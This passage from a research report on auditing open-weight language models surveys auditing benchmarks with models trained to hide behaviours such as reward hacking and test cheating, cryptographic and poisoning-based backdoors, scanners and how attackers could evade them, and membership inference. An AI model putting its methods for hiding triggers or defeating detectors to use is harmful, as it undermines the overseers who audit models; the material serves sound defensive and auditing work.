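so the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from the shared features and that model's own. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B on 100 million matched pairs of activations. Qwen's private set contained a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that controls its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. Nobody had told the method to look for any of these, and steering with them changed the models' replies as expected. In tests on synthetic data, the private sets recovered more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms.

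Auditors cannot make the usual comparison between a base model and its post-trained version for K3, because Moonshot did not publish the base model. They could instead compare K3 with K3.1 Pro, since the weights of both are public.

### Whether these tools improve audits

Researchers test whether a tool helps by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores it) and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. These games are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer cannot play again.

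AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or cheating on programming tests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

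| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. Among models given the milder training against confessing, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference for those that had learned it from example conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points in both groups. The four groups are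 equal in size, so the average gain over all 56 models was close to zero.

The best black-box tools still depend on control over every token the model receives, which anyone who runs the weights privately has. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user-turn sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply. A hosted chat service can block all three by formatting the conversation itself. In this benchmark, control over the input helped auditors more than access to the activations did.

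Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often fail to use good evidence. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But in models that cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, and the agent responded with generic questions about coding. The agent ran on Haiku, a small model, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

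Black-box tools may also do so well because a model will describe its hidden rule when asked in the right way, in which case looking inside adds little. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, depending on facts such as whether logging is on. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation and some learned a false one. An auditing agent then saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

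When the explanations were truthful, asking for them did at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, the best tools, which were gradient methods, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradient methods measure how strongly a small change in each part of the input would shift the answer. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They mostly showed which facts the model was reading, but the auditor needed to know which of those facts decided the outcome.

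*How to train your model organism* (2026) also suggests that such benchmarks partly measure how often their models put their biases into words. Across 163 models with planted biases, this rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by looking inside, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30. An agent had to predict the effects of many such edits, with or without an interpretability tool. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two newer methods that describe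 activations in ordinary language, and none improved the predictions. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them.

That test allowed the agent to read activations but not to change anything. In a real audit, someone with the weights could make the edit and run the model again. The methods for reading activations are also still changing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) improved one of the language-based methods on auditing tasks such as catching a silent fabrication, but found that training it for longer could make it worse at some of them.

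### From public weights to known behaviour

Even so, it is tempting to think that better tools will eventually settle the matter, because everything about the model is in the file. The argument runs:

1. The weights and architecture fix how the model responds to every input.
2. The weights and architecture are public.
3. If public information fixes a fact, an auditor can find out that fact.
4. Therefore an auditor can find out how the model responds to every input.

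The first premise is true if "responds" means the probability the model gives to each possible reply. The host's filter and sampling settings determine what a customer sees. The second premise is true of K3 if the auditor is asking about the official file, not a modified copy.

An auditor who has a model's weights can easily find out what it does on a given input by running it. Looking for a backdoor is different, because the auditor has to find out whether any input at all makes the model misbehave. The weights determine the answer, but the auditor may not be able to work it out, just as nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess even though the rules determine it.

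Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are

(10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵

possible triggers. At a million trials per second, trying them all would take about 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe. K3's vocabulary is larger and gives about 10²⁶. A trigger could also be longer, or it could be a topic or a style of writing with no fixed wording.

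A search can be feasible even when the search space is large. A combination lock with 10²⁵ settings can be easy to open for someone who can see its mechanism, as an auditor with the weights can see a model's. The auditor could then find any backdoor if there were always an efficient way to read it off the weights.

### What cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard assumptions, a classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Its two main results differ considerably in scope.

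The more general result applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. The attacker adds a checking routine to the model that treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the routine controls the output. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with a full description of the altered model. An inspector might notice the checking routine, because this construction does not disguise it, but still could not produce a trigger.

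The stronger result hides the existence of the backdoor from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer. The first computes

sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

where the gᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker picks gᵢ that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and reverses the decision. Telling these gᵢ from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which post-quantum cryptography relies. The result for the second type, a network with ReLU units, rests on a different hardness assumption.

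The attacker in this second result runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To rule out this attack, a developer would have to prove both that it had trained the model as described and that it had not tampered with the random numbers.

The second result does not cover language models, so it does not show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in K3. Training a language model repeatedly changes all its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a rigged starting point would survive that. They call this result a proof of concept. The first result alone refutes the third premise, because it gives a case in which public weights determine a fact that no efficient auditor can find.

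Many real attackers have less control than the attacker in these proofs and can only slip bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker has no such advantage. The backdoor works only if the model learns, from labelled examples, the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result.

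However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the weights do not provide them. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness. The developer of an open-weight model can do both, so Kaneko's result is more reassuring about strangers who plant pages on the web than about a developer the auditor distrusts.

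### How little poison is enough

A stranger could plant a backdoor in a model with relatively few pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

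The 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. If the number of documents stayed the same for a corpus the size of Kimi K2's, one token in 37 million would be poisoned. That is a big extrapolation, because K2 and K3 are far larger than any model in the experiment.

Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, but they did so in fine-tuning, where an attacker would have to tamper with a much smaller and more closely managed dataset. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. The result with 250 documents is therefore evidence that an attacker needs few documents to plant a backdoor, but much weaker evidence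 that the backdoor would still work in a finished assistant.

### Scanning open weights for backdoors

Real backdoors may be much easier to find than the cryptographic ones, because ordinary training leaves traces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, based on research that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It uses three such traces:

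- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When the scanner prompts a model with nothing but the special tokens of its chat template, the model often writes out fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model works. Attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. If the backdoor always gives the same reply, the randomness of the output also collapses.
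- Part of the trigger is often enough to set the backdoor off. In some models, a single token will do.

The scanner collects the leaked text, cuts it into candidate strings, tests them and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no examples of the trigger and no information about what the backdoor does. The third trace makes the search far easier. If one token out of 100,000 is enough, there are 10⁵ candidates to try instead of 10²⁵.

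Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code, which is a harder case because the output varies.

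These results depend on what the attacker does. An attacker could train the model not to react to parts of the trigger, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues built already mostly ignored similar-looking strings. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends it as only one of several defences. K3 is also 200 times the size of the largest model tested.

Other methods give up some precision or generality. The one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for text related to a trigger rather than the exact trigger. On a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, its top results were phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but a human auditor could guess the trigger from them. For another model, whose trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method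 pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. It calculates a statistic from the fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights but not overall, and Khilar does not fix this failure.

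An operator can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave, with near-perfect accuracy on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. Some were trained without any knowledge of the trigger. Stopping the behaviour is a separate problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features that detect a trigger almost perfectly do not necessarily control what the model does next. The probes need access to activations while the model is running, so a customer who uses K3 on someone else's server would have to rely on the host to run them.

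## What the weights reveal about the training data

With most open-weight models, an auditor who suspects that someone added poisoned pages to the training data cannot search that data, and has only the developer's description and whatever can be recovered from the weights. Either source can show that the developer used a certain text, but it is much harder to show that the developer did not use it.

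### What developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models publish little about their pretraining data, and often less with each release. The audit *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) scored the official documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades developers on what they disclose. Twenty-seven of the releases were open-weight and 14 were fully open.

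| Criterion | Open-weight (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| All methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each subject area or type of source | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail for others to obtain the data | 0 | 14 |
| Code for training and running the model | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and every test reported | 0 | 0 |
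| Mean score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |

The best open-weight release scored 10, and the worst fully open release scored 14. Part of this gap comes from the method, because Islam and Zaman used access to data and code both to group the releases and to score them. Their sample includes no Kimi model.

The audit also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, releases lost 38 points on individual criteria and gained 28. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama 1 report lists seven sources and gives the share of each, such as 67 percent for the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5 percent for books. The Llama 3.1 report gives shares only for four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge.

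A developer scored zero if its documents did not meet the whole criterion, even if it had disclosed something relevant or followed the practice. Meta measured how far Llama 3.1's training data overlapped with some important benchmarks, but scored zero because it did not do so for every benchmark it reported. It also stated how much computation it used, but scored zero because it did not explain how it calculated the figure. A developer whose practices had not changed could lose a point if its new report did not say that the old description still applied. A developer could also earn a point by stating that it did not do something, such as license data. The scores measure how much a reader can learn from the documents, and nobody checked the documents against the data.

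### Measuring what a model has memorised

Models memorise some of their training text, so the weights can provide evidence of what a model was trained on that does not depend on the developer's word. Testers usually give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it writes the continuation word for word. They used to do this once per passage, always taking the most likely next token. Someone with the weights can instead calculate the probability p of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

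The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90 percent, it will reproduce all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token continuation as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, the model has to give the tokens an average probability of about 87 percent, and ordinary prose is rarely so predictable.

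They applied the test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time, and used the first half of each window to prompt for the second. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation. The next table counts only continuations that reach the stated probability. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both books shown.

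| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. On average, it had memorised only about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also gave it just the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* book and let it continue from its own output. It wrote out the whole book almost perfectly, with no further help except a small fix at the ends of chapters.

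High probabilities could in principle come from good guessing, so the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of their threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The passages it reproduced from one of the books were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which are all over the web. An extracted passage therefore proves that the model trained on that passage, but not that it trained on the book.

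The method probably misses a good deal of the memorized text. It extracted about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. It also counts a continuation as a failure if a single comma differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to include near misses with little computation. The algorithm tracks the most probable continuations, selects those that differ only slightly from the original, and uses their probabilities to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a near copy.

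Cooper and colleagues tested only base models, which continue raw text. K3's base model is not public, so an auditor would have to test the finished assistant. Post-training may hide some of what the model memorised in pretraining, but the model also memorises text from post-training itself. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that finished models readily reproduce examples from their post-training. The researchers matched these examples by meaning, because comparing strings of characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of them due to trivial differences. They then trained a base model on the recovered examples, which gave it a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

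These findings matter legally because an open-weight developer distributes the model itself. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model containing most of a novel may legally be a copy or adaptation of it, and that every download may count as distributing one. US courts have so far not accepted that argument, and a fair-use defence might succeed even if they did. The same results make class actions harder, because most books are not memorised to the extent that J. K. Rowling's is.

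### Estimating the rest of the data

Memorised passages are a small and unrepresentative sample of the training data. Some researchers have tried to recover its overall character from how training changed the weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and searches a large public corpus for documents that would have pushed the weights in the same direction. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, training on the chosen documents gave 80 percent accuracy, against 65 percent for random documents and 88 percent for the best comparison model. The chosen documents had much the same effect as the real training data, but they need not have been in it.

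*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each domain. It blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions to imitate the missing checkpoints between them. In the best results, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, but both models are more than a thousand times smaller than K3.

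Both methods need the weights from before the training in question, so with K3 an auditor could at most try them on the step to K3.1 Pro.

### Testing for a particular text

A publisher usually wants to know about one text, and the model may have trained on it without memorising it. Membership inference looks for weaker traces. The basic version uses the model's loss on the text, the average negative log-probability that training drives down, so the tester concludes that the model trained on text x if

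L(x; θ) < τ

where θ stands for the model's weights and τ is a threshold the tester chooses.

The trouble is that some texts are much easier to predict than others. A standard recipe has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. A better test also measures the loss of a reference model θ₀, ideally the same model trained without the text, and looks at the difference:

L(x; θ₀) − L(x; θ) > τ

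Suppose a model trained on a physics paper but not on a certain recipe, and the losses are as follows, in natural logarithms per token:

| | Recipe (not used) | Physics paper (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the tested model | 1.500 | 2.600 |
| Loss of the reference model | 1.525 | 2.650 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The basic test wrongly picks the recipe, and the reference test picks the paper. But the recipe's loss also fell, because the tested model had trained on similar texts, and this side effect varies a lot from text to text.

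*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports differences close to these from the best-controlled experiment so far. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its OLMo models, including the order of the training data. Banaei and colleagues repeated one stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, covering 50 billion tokens, and changed only 0.2 percent of the slots in the sequence. In those slots they put one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The reference model was the institute's own run, which was identical except for these changes.

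Training once on documents new to the model lowered their loss by 0.022 more than that of their unused partners. The partners' losses fell by 0.024 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The physics paper's difference of 0.050 is therefore less than one standard deviation above that average. If the reductions for unused documents follow a bell curve, a threshold low enough to flag the paper would also flag about 18 percent of those documents.

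Researchers often summarise such tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5. The basic loss test had an AUC of 0.519. The reference test reached 0.767 with the identical twin, 0.745 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 0.603 with the checkpoint from before this stage of training. Nobody outside Moonshot has reference models for K3 comparable to the first two. Another company's model could serve as the reference, but it would differ from K3 by far more than one training document.

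Even with the twin, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents used in training at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused ones. If a publisher tested 100,000 articles and the model had trained on 5,000 of them, the test would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 950, so only 17 percent of the flagged articles would be training data. If the model had trained on just 200 of the articles, that share would be less than 1 percent.

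Some cases are easier. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52 percent of posts from the question site Stack Exchange. It detected 79 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times, though that figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs. Evidence also adds up over a collection. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group, but with the earlier checkpoint as the reference, it took 87. The unused documents have to match the suspected ones closely, though. Training on some papers from the preprint site arXiv lowered the model's loss on unused arXiv papers by 0.042, which is more than the extra 0.023 drop from training on a paper itself.

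Better tests have helped less than one might expect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters and still found AUCs below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 tests that need no reference model on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. A model is trained on trillions of tokens, most of them once or a few times, so each text has little effect, and later training overwrites part of that effect.

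Published weights allow one stronger kind of test, because the tester can train the model further. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the beginning of a text and uses reinforcement learning to reward continuations closer to the original. The test assumes that the model will more easily reconstruct texts it was trained on. It distinguished arXiv papers used in training from unused ones with an AUC of 0.92, but the unused papers were all newer, so it may partly have detected their age. On pairs of Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce that problem, the AUC was 0.61.

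### Why the evidence runs one way

A high score on a membership test is also weak proof that a model was trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser has to show how often the test would give a false positive if the developer had not used the text. Measuring this would require training the same model many times without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so. Testing other texts that the developer could not have used does not solve the problem, because they may differ from the disputed text in other ways.

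Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen Harry Potter's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. Publishing a text changes what other web pages say, and the model is trained on those pages too.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text: extraction of a long and distinctive passage, a statistical watermark that the author put into the text before publishing it, and a canary, which is a random string that the author hides in a page. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article where only web crawlers will see it. Anyone with the weights can then calculate the probability that the model assigns to each of the billion possible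 numbers and rank them. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number's rank is random, so the chance that it falls among the k most probable out of N is at most k/N. For the top thousand, that chance is one in a million. This method works only if the author planted the number before the model was trained.

None of these methods can show that a text was absent from the training data. Pythia 12B trained on *Harry Potter*, but almost none of the book can be extracted from it. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not train on a passage, then tries to extract the passage and fails. If the model is like Llama 3.1 70B, extraction fails for about 99.4 percent of the passages it trained on and practically all of those it did not. The failure therefore lowers the probability that the model trained on the passage from 50 percent to only 49.85 percent.

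Failing to extract a very popular book from a large model is somewhat more informative, but models of similar size differ widely. Extraction recovered 49 percent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 and 6 percent from models by DeepSeek and Qwen, respectively. A high membership score also does not mean that extraction will work. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest on a membership test by Hayes and colleagues, 713 had been in the training data, but extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

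Showing that a model was not trained on a text therefore requires access to the training corpus. Banaei and colleagues could be fairly sure that their test documents were not in OLMo's training data because they had searched all 8.3 tebibytes of it for shared passages of 40 words or more. The search would still miss a paraphrase, and an auditor who doubts the developer would also need evidence that the published corpus is the one the developer used.

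### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data, which can make a model look more capable than it is. A developer that keeps its training data private cannot prove to outsiders that its model is free of contamination.

Outsiders have a better chance than usual of proving that a model was trained on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems, which Shi and colleagues found much easier to detect than other texts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, their better tests had an average AUC of 0.88, against about 0.6 for most other data. Repetition alone does not explain the difference, because ordinary web pages in the sample were harder to detect even though they appeared nine times on average in the training data, against six for the GSM8K problems.

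These tests still need comparable questions that the model has not seen, and reinforcement learning can hide evidence that a model was trained on benchmark questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on benchmark questions and then applied reinforcement learning. Every detection method became less accurate on every benchmark, even though the models' scores remained inflated by what they had learned from the questions. The experiment used at most 156 training steps, far fewer than some published reasoning models have had, and the researchers expect longer training to make detection no better than guessing. Moonshot also trained K3 with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, so finding no contamination in K3 would be weak evidence that there was none.

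Agarwal's finding that K3 often named the blackmail test it was taking is stronger evidence, although the training data may have included an article about the test rather than the test itself. The most reliable remedy is to use questions written after K3's release on 27 July 2026, which avoids the need for detection. Downloaded weights stay fixed, so these questions cannot have been in the training data. They also have to be new in substance, because the training data may include the original version of a reworded problem.

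### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets, list the web domains from which they took the most text, and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They give the total size only in broad ranges and do not have to list individual works.

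The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so a company outside Europe that offers one to European users has to comply.

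Open-source developers get a partial exemption. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still have to publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses or above a certain scale. K3's licence requires one from large hosting businesses, so on the Commission's reading K3 does not qualify.

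A free licence might not have helped Moonshot either, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the total is

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

which is just under the limit. About 16 trillion tokens would reach it, and post-training counts as well, so K3 is probably above it. A developer can contest the presumption, but otherwise it also has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

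Outsiders can only partly check a developer's summary of its training data. They can show that the summary is incomplete by extracting from the model long passages that appear only on a website the developer should have listed. But the summary may omit most of the data even if they find no such passages.

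## What it takes to verify how a model was trained

Outsiders need to trust a developer much less if it publishes its whole training corpus rather than a summary, but they still have to believe that this corpus alone produced the released weights. Checking that exactly is hard because computers do not always get the same result when they add the same numbers. Open-1B, the first language model built to allow an exact check, came out in September 2026 and is small.

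### What fully open models offer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the best-known series of fully open models. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's announcement of the November 2025 generation, uses "model flow" to mean the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website lists the model's training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles as public. Marin, a community project, released a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025.

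The largest fully open models belong to the K2 Horizon family, which MBZUAI (2026), the university in Abu Dhabi behind K2-V2, launched on 3 September. The six models have between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, and the announcement calls all of them fully open. At launch, however, the flagship's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, offered only the final weights and said that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". Until then, outsiders cannot use those files to check how the model was trained. The card for a smaller model, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, listed even the final weights as still to come.

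Of these models, only the K2 Horizon flagship is close to the open-weight leaders, mainly on coding and agentic tasks. Apertus has at most 70 billion parameters, and its developers compare it with open models of similar size. Among very small models, the gap between fully open and open-weight models was already closing in 2025. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully open model with 3 billion parameters from the chip company AMD was competitive with open-weight models of its size, while earlier fully open ones had been well behind on mathematics and general knowledge.

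Public training data lets researchers look for the source of a model's reply. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds long stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, a researcher may find the same sentence on a web page in the corpus. That page is a likely source, but the model could also have learned the date from pages that word it differently. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without that page.

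A public recipe also helps readers interpret test scores. Instella's pretraining data includes 28.5 million tokens of variations on training problems from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark its developers wanted it to do well on. Using a benchmark's training problems is legitimate, but a reader who knows about it will treat a high GSM8K score as weaker evidence of general mathematical ability. K3's users have no such information about its training data.

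Checkpoints show how abilities develop during training. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers have used Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, to study when models memorise text. On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, a newer suite of five base models for the same kind of work. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a university group to experiment with.

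### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Someone with a large enough cluster could try to verify Olmo 3 by repeating its training. The result would be a similar model with different weights. The cause is visible in a sum that almost any programming language can do:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Computers store these numbers in binary, with a limited number of digits. Binary cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal cannot express a third, and the computer rounds again after every addition. In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after the next addition. In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5. Much of the arithmetic in training uses 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant decimal digits, so the rounding is far coarser than in this example.

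A training step consists largely of long sums, and how the numbers are grouped depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor may add a list from beginning to end, while a GPU splits it among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial sums in a pattern that differs between GPU models. In a cluster, each GPU adds up the corrections to the weights from its own share of the text, and the cluster then adds these totals together, so eight GPUs group the same numbers differently from 48. Ordinary data-loading software may also put the texts in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

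Chips also round differently when computing a × b + c. Some round once at the end, while others round after both the multiplication and the addition. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and NVIDIA's normally do not. The same random seed gives different random numbers on Apple and NVIDIA GPUs. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it only ensures that the same machine gives the same result twice.

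Every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit of one weight spreads to the others. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders cannot exactly verify the training of OLMo, Apertus or Marin, even though all the ingredients are public. If someone repeats the training and gets different weights, they cannot tell whether rounding or an undisclosed change caused the difference.

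### Spot checks with a tolerance

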